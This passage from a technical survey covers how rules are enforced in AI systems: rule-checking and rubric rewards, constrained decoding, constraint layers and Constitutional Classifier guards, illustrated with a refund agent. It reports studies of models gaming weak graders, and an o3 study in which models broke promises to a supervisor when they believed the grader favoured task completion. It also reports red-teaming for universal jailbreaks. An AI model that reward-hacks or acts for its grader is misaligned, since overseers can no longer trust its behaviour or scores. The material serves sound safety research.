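They wrote 29 more constraint types for training, called IFTrain, each with a short program that checks whether a reply meets it. For every prompt, the model writes 16 replies and the programs score them. Training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A reward for R2 would likewise teach the agent nothing when it checks identity in every attempt or in none.

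Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on IFTrain and the IFEval constraint types together. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which tests new constraints. The skill carried over, but the model still failed more than half of the new constraints. Models did better on both tests after training on prompts that combined several constraints. They did worse on familiar constraints when the numbers in them, such as a sentence limit, fell outside the range used in training.

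Many rules that matter to users concern content, which calls for a rubric reward. Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, a grading model marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the reply meets. AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, tests whether training carries over to rules of this kind. The results differ sharply:

- Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained one model on IFTrain and another on their own data, LIFT-Train, which rewards content as well as format.
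- *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combined 14,000 prompts that programs can check with long conversations in which the model had to keep following earlier instructions.
- *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used about 900 examples with rubrics written by experts.

| Reward | Model | IFBench | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFTrain and IFEval types (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Tülu 3 8B | 25.5 → 44.6 | – |
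| IFTrain (Goldstein and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 → 43.0 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 → 27.8 | 39.2 → 40.1 |
| Programs and long conversations (*Rufus-Air*) | Rufus-Air | 63.8 → 77.8 | 45.5 → 62.9 |
| Expert rubrics (*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*) | Qwen3 4B | – | up 8.4 points |

Training on wording and format carried over to new constraints of the same sort, with gains of 14 to 19 points. It did not carry over to the experts' criteria in the one experiment that tested it alone, though that result comes from a single training run. The two recipes with clear gains on AdvancedIF also trained on conversations or on rubrics, but the models and scoring differ too much to tell what caused the gains. A shop that rewards its agent for following R1 can expect some improvement on other format rules, but has little reason to expect the agent to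 become more polite.

LIFT-Train raised the score on its own benchmark by 39.9 points, but raised scores on other benchmarks by at most about one point. The same scoring function and grading model produced both the training reward and the score on its own benchmark, so part of the large gain may come from the model learning what this grader accepts.

### When the score rises and the replies get worse

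Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of how a program can reward a reply that doesn't answer the question. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires certain keywords and a minimum length. The trained model only repeats the keywords in bold type. On a general test of chat quality, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. Goldstein and colleagues saw the same problem with IFTrain. As the reward approached its maximum, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18.

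Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model gets a higher reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One remedy is to reward general quality too. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus when a reward model gave a high rating to a reply that met the constraints, and subtracted points when the rating was low. The chat quality score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so the model lost most of its gain on unseen constraints.

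Combining programs with a grading model from the start seems to work better. *VerIF* (2025) used programs to check form and a language model to check content and style. Without the language model, the score on a broad Chinese benchmark fell from 72% to 59%. Without the programs, the IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.2%. The shop could likewise have a program count decisions for R1 and a grading model read refusals for R3.

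A grading model can also be wrong, and the model being trained learns to exploit its mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with rubric rewards from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept every other setting the same. Three frontier models from different companies judged the answers separately, and their judgments were not used as rewards.

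At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three outside judges rejected. On medical questions with the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. Before training, the weak grader had agreed with the outside judges on 83% of medical criteria and the strong grader on 92%, so a fairly small difference in accuracy had a large effect.

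Both graders accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied claims as stated, and gave credit for only mentioning the right topic. For R3, the shop should therefore ask about one thing at a time. If the criterion is "Is polite and does not judge the customer", a grader could pass an answer that is polite but judges the customer.

A better grader doesn't fix a bad rubric. On medical prompts from the strong-grader run, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate.

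Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubric's weighting as a reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding something or for being correct. After training, answers met more of the criteria for containing something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoidance or correctness (49.6%, down from 51.6%). This matters for R3, which is a rule about what to avoid. If the shop gives R3 a small weight in a long list of things that a refusal should include, training may not make the model follow it any better.

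These results come from one training run per setting, and the outside judges are themselves models.

### Why a grader is weaker evidence after training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply, $B$ is the grader's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Before training, nothing has pushed the model towards replies with a high $B$, so a high score is reasonable evidence of quality. Training then raises $J$ in whatever way is easiest, so if $B$ is easier to raise than $r_{\text{true}}$, the scores go up without the replies improving.

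Training can remove the shop's evidence of R3 violations while some violations remain. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 refusals break R3 by judging the customer, and the grader flags 180 of these and no others. The measured violation rate is 18%, close to the true 20%. Training then removes every kind of refusal that the grader flags. If the rest keep their proportions, 20 of every 820 refusals still break R3, or 2.4%, but the measured rate is zero. It would also be zero if the true rate were 10% or 50%. The true rate could well rise, since a refusal like reply C earns more reward than a clean one.

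A held-out grader never supplies any reward, so the model hasn't been trained to exploit its mistakes. If it also catches 90% of violations, and its misses are unrelated to the first grader's, it will catch about 18 of the remaining 20, giving a measured violation rate of about 2.2%. If it misses the same ones, the measured rate will still be zero. Researchers therefore usually choose a held-out grader from a different family of models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another family. A growing gap between the two scores is the warning sign. The shop should also have people label some refusals now and then, because a held-out grader gradually becomes less useful if the shop keeps choosing whichever version of the agent it scores highest.

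Formulas can have the same problem as grading models. If identity checks slow the agent down or reduce its reward, training on the formula for R2 could teach it to split a large refund into two of $310, and a test that uses the same formula would miss this. Gradient attacks that reuse the training penalty fail for much the same reason.

Developers can also make the training grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model does not keep training against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. With either method, developers still need a separate grader after training.

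### The rule or the grader

Besides learning a particular grader's mistakes, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, this model behaves well and looks the same in ordinary tests as one that has learned the rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

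Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how a model behaves, so any difference between the copies should come from what they had learned about the grader and the leadership.

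The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

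Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed little over the run. A separate experiment used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

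The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and models that also go through safety training may behave differently. Even so, the shop has reason to be careful with R3. An agent that avoids judging customers because it expects a grader to read its refusals may judge them when it expects no grader, or when it thinks the grader gives more weight to closing cases quickly. A held-out grader doesn't fully solve this, since the agent may behave well for any grader it notices. The shop should therefore make its tests look as much like ordinary customer cases as possible, and should also sample real refusals after launch.

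### What it costs to change a rule

Despite these weaknesses, a graded reward can train a model to follow almost any rule that someone can explain in a sentence. For example, one of OpenAI's rules is that replies about self-harm should acknowledge the user's emotional state, which no temporal formula or list of words could capture. OpenAI notes that the method works less well when quality is hard to break into clear rules, as with a good essay, and suggests using human feedback for these cases.

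The main alternative for R3 is to have people rate replies, which takes a lot of work to set up and to change. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, annotators rated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, roughly 27,000 replies in total. For the rule-based method, people labelled 518 replies by hand, although they had to label each one for every relevant proposition.

Mistakes in human ratings are also slow to find. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on such ratings refused every harmless request in the test set because too few of the rated examples showed a refusal as the wrong answer. They discovered this only after a full reinforcement learning run, and had to add refusals to the data by hand and train again. With rule-based rewards, they could correct a proposition's wording and see the effect on all the labelled examples at once.

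Suppose the shop extends R3 to also forbid speculating in refusals about why the customer wants a refund. With human ratings, it would have to write new instructions and have people review thousands of old replies, since some of the highly rated ones may now break the rule. With a rule-based reward, it would write one more proposition, label perhaps a hundred refusals to test the grader, and refit the weights in minutes. In both cases, the agent's behaviour changes only after another round of training, and the shop then has to test the retrained agent with a grader that wasn't used in training.

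## Restricting or correcting the output

Training the shop's agent on R1, however long it lasts, can't rule out a case file with two decisions or none, because the softmax always leaves those outputs some probability. Constrained decoding removes that probability while the model generates its reply. It doesn't change the weights, so any change the shop makes to the permitted form takes effect in the next reply.

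### How constrained decoding works

The developer describes the permitted outputs with a grammar or an automaton. An automaton is a set of states, each with a list of tokens that may come next and the state that each of them leads to. For R1, the shop could require a case file of the form {"decision": "…"}, with "approve", "decline" or "refer" between the quotation marks. At every step, the program does four things:

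1. It looks up which tokens can still lead to a permitted file.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which researchers call masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws a token and moves the automaton to the next state.

Let $\pi(z\mid h)$ be the model's probability for token $z$ after the prompt and text so far, $h$, and let $A(h)$ be the set of permitted tokens. The new probability is

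$$q(z\mid h)=\frac{\pi(z\mid h)}{\alpha(h)}\ \text{ if } z\in A(h),\ \text{ otherwise } 0,\qquad \alpha(h)=\sum_{a\in A(h)}\pi(a\mid h)$$

The sum $\alpha(h)$ is the permitted mass, the share of the model's own probability that falls on permitted tokens.

The file for R1 must begin with a brace, so the program writes one even if the model would almost certainly have started with "Dear customer". It writes the field name in the same way. For the decision, suppose each option is a single token and the model gives "approve" 0.40, "decline" 0.24 and "refer" 0.16, with the other 0.20 on words such as "pending". The three permitted options total 0.80, and dividing each by that total gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. After the decision, the automaton allows only the closing quotation mark and brace, so the model can't add a second decision.

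### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output has the form the grammar describes, but a model can run out of tokens or time before it finishes. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in about 6% of programming tasks when they constrained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to write well-typed code. Without the constraint, it happened in 0.1%.

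The guarantee also covers only the rules written into the grammar. In another experiment, the same researchers had models write configuration files in the TOML format, which doesn't allow a file to define the same key twice. This kind of grammar can't express that rule. Without the grammar, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid files out of 1,000, and 66 of them had a duplicate key. With it, 6.6% of files were still invalid. The shop would have the same problem with R1 if its grammar accepted any well-formed file, since a file could then contain two "decision" fields. The grammar also has to specify the exact list of fields.

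None of this ensures that the decision is correct. A file that approves a refund the policy forbids is as valid as one that declines it. If the file also has a free-text field for the reason, any grammar that allows ordinary sentences will allow "You should have read the terms", so R3 needs a guard that checks content. A grammar for the case file also doesn't enforce R2, which depends on the earlier tool calls.

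### How masking distorts the choice

Masking blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how probable a valid ending is after each remaining token. This can change which valid output the model produces. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with binary strings of length five, where a string may start with 0 only if all its digits are 0. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

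Suppose the model picks every digit at random, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. If the constraint only removed the invalid strings, each of the 17 valid strings would have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. But masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. The grammar permits both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time, and the grammar then requires the other four digits to be 0.

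The permitted masses account for the whole difference. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that masking divides the model's original probability for a valid output by the product of the permitted masses along the way:

$$q(z_{1:T})=\frac{\pi(z_{1:T})}{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\alpha(h_t)}$$

For 00000, the permitted mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four. Dividing by the product, 1/16, raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, the permitted mass is 1 throughout, so its probability stays at 1/32, about half of what it should be.

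Small shortfalls add up over a long output. Twenty steps with a permitted mass of 0.9 multiply its probability by about 8, and a single step at 0.05 multiplies it by 20. Reddy and colleagues measure the total as the average of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}$$

over the constrained outputs. This sum overstates the harm somewhat, since even a perfect method has to move probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. If the product of permitted masses were the same for every valid output, their relative chances wouldn't change at all. The distortion comes from differences between the products.

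It can affect R1 too. Suppose the model splits some words into two tokens, and in certain cases its most likely word is "reject", which isn't on the list. It gives "re" a probability of 0.7, "decline" 0.2 and "approve" 0.1. After "re", it gives "ject" 0.95 and "fer" 0.05. The grammar allows "re", because "refer" begins that way, but then blocks "ject", so the agent refers 70% of these cases to staff. The model's own probabilities, rescaled to the three valid words, would be about 10% for "refer", 60% for "decline" and 30% for "approve".

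The shop can avoid this completely because there are only three valid outputs. A program can compute the model's probability for each whole word, rescale the three numbers and choose among the words. The shop could also log the three words' total probability before rescaling and have a person review any case where it was very low, since most of the probability was then on outputs the form doesn't allow.

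### Correcting the distortion

Longer outputs have too many valid possibilities to list. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the program discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. On average, this takes fewer than two attempts with the binary strings, but a thousand if only one output in a thousand is valid.

Özgü and colleagues show that a perfect correction would multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unrestricted from there, would produce a valid output. After a 0, that chance is 1/16, and after a 1 it is 1. The two possible first digits therefore get weights in the ratio 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. For real grammars, this chance requires too much computation to find exactly, so practical methods estimate it.

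Grammar-aligned decoding uses earlier samples to estimate how likely a partial output is to lead to a valid one. Its best-known version, ASAp, records which beginnings led to dead ends and makes them less probable in later samples. The estimates approach the right values over many samples but can be poor at first.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes back and changes tokens within a single output. In the paper's example, a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives a 57% probability to matrix_rank, which this version no longer has, and 19% to linalg.matrix_rank, which would be correct. Under masking, the model starts with "matrix", cannot continue with "rank", and writes matrix_power 58% of the time, although that function's original probability was 0.2%.

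AdapTrack responds when the total probability of the permitted continuations drops sharply after "matrix_". With "rank" ruled out, the probability of starting with "matrix" should have been 0.55% instead of 60.46%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 code files from GitHub that call functions with changed names. Across four models, the share of exactly correct first answers rose from 30–36% with masking to 41–49%. On general programming tasks, the gain was at most five percentage points. Going back also works only if nobody has seen the text yet, so it can't be used for a reply that appears on the customer's screen as the agent writes it.

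Özgü and colleagues propose a correction called SHIM, which learns its estimates in advance. To apply a grammar, the masking software already runs a parser, which tracks the position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks progress within the current word. The researchers let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, recorded the parser and lexer states at every token, and noted whether each finished output was valid. A small statistical model learns from this record to predict whether an output will be valid, given the two states and the next token. Fitting it takes at most five minutes per grammar. SHIM keeps the masking, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the grammar.

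They compared the methods on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The measure is the KL divergence from the correct distribution, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Averaged over the grammars, the results were:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

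The limit of 100 samples puts ASAp at a disadvantage because it improves with more samples, but the researchers couldn't run it for longer. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one output. SHIM was closer to the target than masking on three of the four database queries tested and further away on the fourth. All these figures measure how well a method preserves the model's own probabilities, and a model that assigns high probability to bad answers will still produce them.

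Reddy and colleagues instead have the model write an unconstrained draft, add the draft to the prompt, and then generate the final output under the constraint. Because the answer is already in the text, the required format becomes much more probable, which raises the permitted mass. In their example, the model must solve $3(2x-1)=81$ for $x$ and give the answer in a single JSON field. Constrained decoding without a draft gives 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, while the version with a draft gives the correct answer, 14.

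Drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. On school mathematics, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest from 86.4% to 95.2%. However, drafting requires a second round of generation.

To check whether masking caused the low scores, the researchers separated its effect from that of the prompt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, describing the format in the prompt lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding masking lowered them by another 9 to 28. This is strong evidence that masking hurts accuracy here, but weaker evidence for the explanation of why it does. A model that must begin with the answer field also loses the chance to work through the problem first, and the error in the example looks like a calculation that stopped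 one step early. Drafting would address either problem, but it recovers only part of the loss. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% of the problems with a plain prompt, 47.6% under masking and 58.6% with a draft.

Under both explanations, the refund agent should work through the case in free text before it fills in the decision.

### When constraints help and when they hurt

Even without distortion, a constraint does harm if it forbids correct outputs. Biagiola and colleagues studied this with TypeScript, a programming language that checks types, such as whether a function receives a number or text. The constraint they tested accepts only part of the language. For instance, it rejects any call to a function defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows.

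In one task, a model began writing a call to isPalindrome, a helper function it would normally have defined later. The constraint blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other attempts, the model repeated the same text until it hit the limit. Without the constraint, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constraint would have rejected 982 of them.

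At the lowest randomness setting, all six models solved fewer tasks with the constraint. Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 82.3% to 72.3%, and Gemma-2-2B from 35.7% to 32.0%. Li and colleagues repaired several bugs in a type constraint for the same language. Their version slightly lowered some models' scores but raised one model's score on a set of basic tasks from 36% to 60%. The quality of the constraint software therefore affects how well models perform.

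TOML is simple enough for a grammar to accept every valid file, so Biagiola and colleagues could compare a complete grammar with a deliberately narrower one. The narrower grammar forbade a space before the equals sign, which changes nothing about what a file can express. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
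|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of its unconstrained outputs were invalid. The largest model made almost no syntax errors, so it had little to gain. The trivial ban on a space nearly destroyed the largest model's performance, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments made no difference to any model.

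Training can make a model's output fit a constraint better. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every program that the TypeScript constraint accepted. Qwen-2.5-32B's score under the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. Gemma-2-2B's score without the constraint fell by about three points, probably because the reward didn't depend on whether programs worked.

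A refund form can be too narrow in the same way. If the shop's policy allows partial refunds but the form has no field for the amount, the agent has to record something else, and the case file will be valid but misstate the decision. The shop should run the agent without the constraint on a sample of cases and check which outputs the grammar would have rejected.

### Output layers that satisfy a rule by construction

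A classifier that predicts many labels at once doesn't write tokens in sequence, so a developer needs another way to restrict it. One option is to add a final layer that can produce only outputs that obey the rule. Unlike a constraint loss, this layer makes the rule a hard constraint.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a layer that multiplies the network's probability for each combination of labels by 1 if the combination obeys the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the refund classifier with outputs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the combinations that satisfy R1 have a total probability of 0.504, and rescaling gives "approve" 75.0%, "decline" 21.4% and "refer" 3.6%. The layer rescales whole outputs at once, so it avoids the distortion that masking causes. But it needs a compiled circuit like the one for semantic loss,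 and that circuit can become too large.

CCN+ adjusts the outputs one at a time and keeps each within limits set by the earlier ones. If "approve" is 0.7, for example, it could cap "decline" at 0.3 so that both can't count as true. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025, *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*) does something similar for numbers, using rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a refund must be either zero or between $5 and the price paid. For a $620 order, the layer would change a predicted refund of $640 to $620, and one of $2 to zero, the nearest permitted value.

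Setting values one at a time can leave no valid option for a later value. For example, if a refund must be at least the delivery fee and at most the price paid, a delivery fee above the price leaves no valid refund. The layer's software therefore works out the implied rule, that the fee can't exceed the price, before the network runs. It then applies this rule when it sets the fee. Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators of artificial data on five datasets, and no rows broke a rule when the layer was used. Without it, more than half the rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations, including five in which every row did.

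These guarantees require extra computation. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) found in *CASPER* that Semantic Probabilistic Layers and CCN+ both ran out of time on large problems. Their own layer, CASPER, goes through the outputs in a fixed order and picks the most probable value that the rules still allow. For example, if a rule forbids approval during a fraud review and the classifier gives "approve" 0.5, "decline" 0.3 and "refer" 0.2, CASPER moves "approve" and "decline" to about 0.4 each, with "decline" just ahead, and leaves "refer" at 0.2. Like masking, it fixes early choices without considering how probable the rest will be, so it guarantees a valid answer but not the most probable one. It also derives hidden rules in advance, which takes exponentially longer as the rules tie more outputs together.

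### The same layer in training and afterwards

Because gradients can pass through these layers, a developer can train the network with the layer attached, add it to a finished network, or do both. *PiShield* (2024), a software package of such layers, supports all three uses. Konathala and colleagues ran the comparison directly. An image network had to find the cheapest path across Warcraft maps, and the researchers counted how often its path was valid and how often it was the best one:

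| Where CASPER acted | Valid, 12×12 map | Best path, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 map | Best path, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| In training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| On the output only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit came from applying the layer to the trained network's output. Training with the layer and then removing it left the network about as unreliable as one that never had it, probably because the layer repaired invalid paths during training, so the loss barely penalised the network for producing them. Using the layer both during and after training was slightly better than adding it only afterwards, but the differences are within the variation between runs. On the large maps, almost nine in ten valid paths were still not the best path, so here too the layer guarantees only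 that the output has a valid form.

An earlier study is more favourable to training. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built a layer that enforces linear inequalities and proved that its outputs always satisfy them. Data generators trained with the layer produced data of up to 6.5% higher quality. Adding the layer only after training also brought some improvement, which is useful when the developer can't retrain the model.

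### Repairing a finished prediction

A logic solver outside the network can also correct the output by searching for the valid output that differs least from the prediction. It works with any model and needs no gradients, so it can use exact search where a layer has to use a quick formula. However, if the refund classifier marks both "approve" and "decline" as true, removing either one is a single change, so the smallest-change rule can't choose between them. Because keeping "approve" pays out money, the shop should have the solver take the classifier's probabilities into account or send such cases to staff.

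*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compared this kind of repair with trained layers on artificial tasks. At the level of rule complexity where an ordinary network did worst, 10.5% of its predictions broke a rule. Training with CCN+ raised its accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and solver repair raised it by 3.9. With 16,000 training examples, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while repair still added 1.7. For tasks with numerical outputs, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer increased the average error, and its preparation timed out on the more complex rules. Solver repair reduced the error at every level of rule complexity.

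A network that predicted its labels one after another, each based on the earlier ones, did better still, gaining 7.5 points over the ordinary network and breaking a rule in only 1.1% of its predictions. It was never given the rules, but every training example obeyed them, and it could learn how the labels depend on one another. Because it can't guarantee that every prediction obeys the rules, Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair, which would have to correct only about one prediction in a hundred.

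## Checking text and actions at runtime

Constrained decoding can enforce R1, but R3 still needs a classifier guard and R2 a symbolic monitor.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and developers with a new rule have few or none. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to generate them from the rules. Developers write a constitution, a list of principles about which categories of content a model may and may not produce. For example, it may allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many prompts and replies for each category, and the developers translate and restyle them for variety. They train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge replies. They also add harmless queries from a contractor to the training data, so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary questions.

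The shop could do the same for R3. Its constitution would allow refusals that state facts about the order and forbid refusals that comment on the customer's honesty, care or intelligence. A language model would write several thousand refusals of both kinds, and the shop would train a small classifier on them. To extend the rule, the shop would edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without changing the agent.

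Anthropic used its classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tested them on 10,000 generated prompts designed to get past Claude's own training. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

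People also attacked the system by hand. In a two-month trial of a prototype, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

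### What changed in 2026

The first version judged prompts and replies separately, so it could miss a reply whose meaning depends on the prompt. The same problem arises with R3. If a customer asks "Was I careless not to read the terms?" and the agent answers "Yes, and that's why we can't refund the order", the answer is insulting only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply in its conversation while the model is still writing it. This took 50% more compute than the earlier design.

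To reduce the cost, the developers first screen every conversation with a cheaper classifier. It passes suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the developers can set a low threshold for flagging. The first stage costs about a third as much per conversation as the second and escalates about one conversation in ten. The average cost is therefore about $1/3+1/10\approx0.43$ of the cost of running the stronger classifier on every conversation.

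They then replaced the first stage with something cheaper still. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

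Training the probe takes some care. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token as it appears. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those opening tokens a low score. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

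where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. If three positions have averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3 and $\tau=1$, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Almost all the training signal comes from the position where the probe finds the most evidence of harm. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts the heaviest penalty on the most confident false alarm.

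The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier and combines the two scores. The table compares this system with the earlier stages of the work. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
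|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the conversation | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. But the rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

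The red-teaming evidence for the final system is encouraging but limited. Participants found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty terms and questions had also changed since the earlier tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and much effort.

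### Guards that read the rule text

A Constitutional Classifier learns its rules in training, so adding a rule requires more training. Other guards take the text of the rule as part of their input, so the shop can change R3 by editing a sentence.

General safety classifiers, which are trained on categories such as violence and self-harm, are of little use for enforcing other kinds of rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. Such classifiers have no category for mistaken refunds. The researchers built a bank of about 5,000 rules, combined them into 40,000 policies and generated conversations that followed or broke them. They trained their guard model, also called DynaGuard, on these conversations and ordinary safety data. On 543 test conversations with rules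 that did not appear in training, the version with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, a widely used safety guard.

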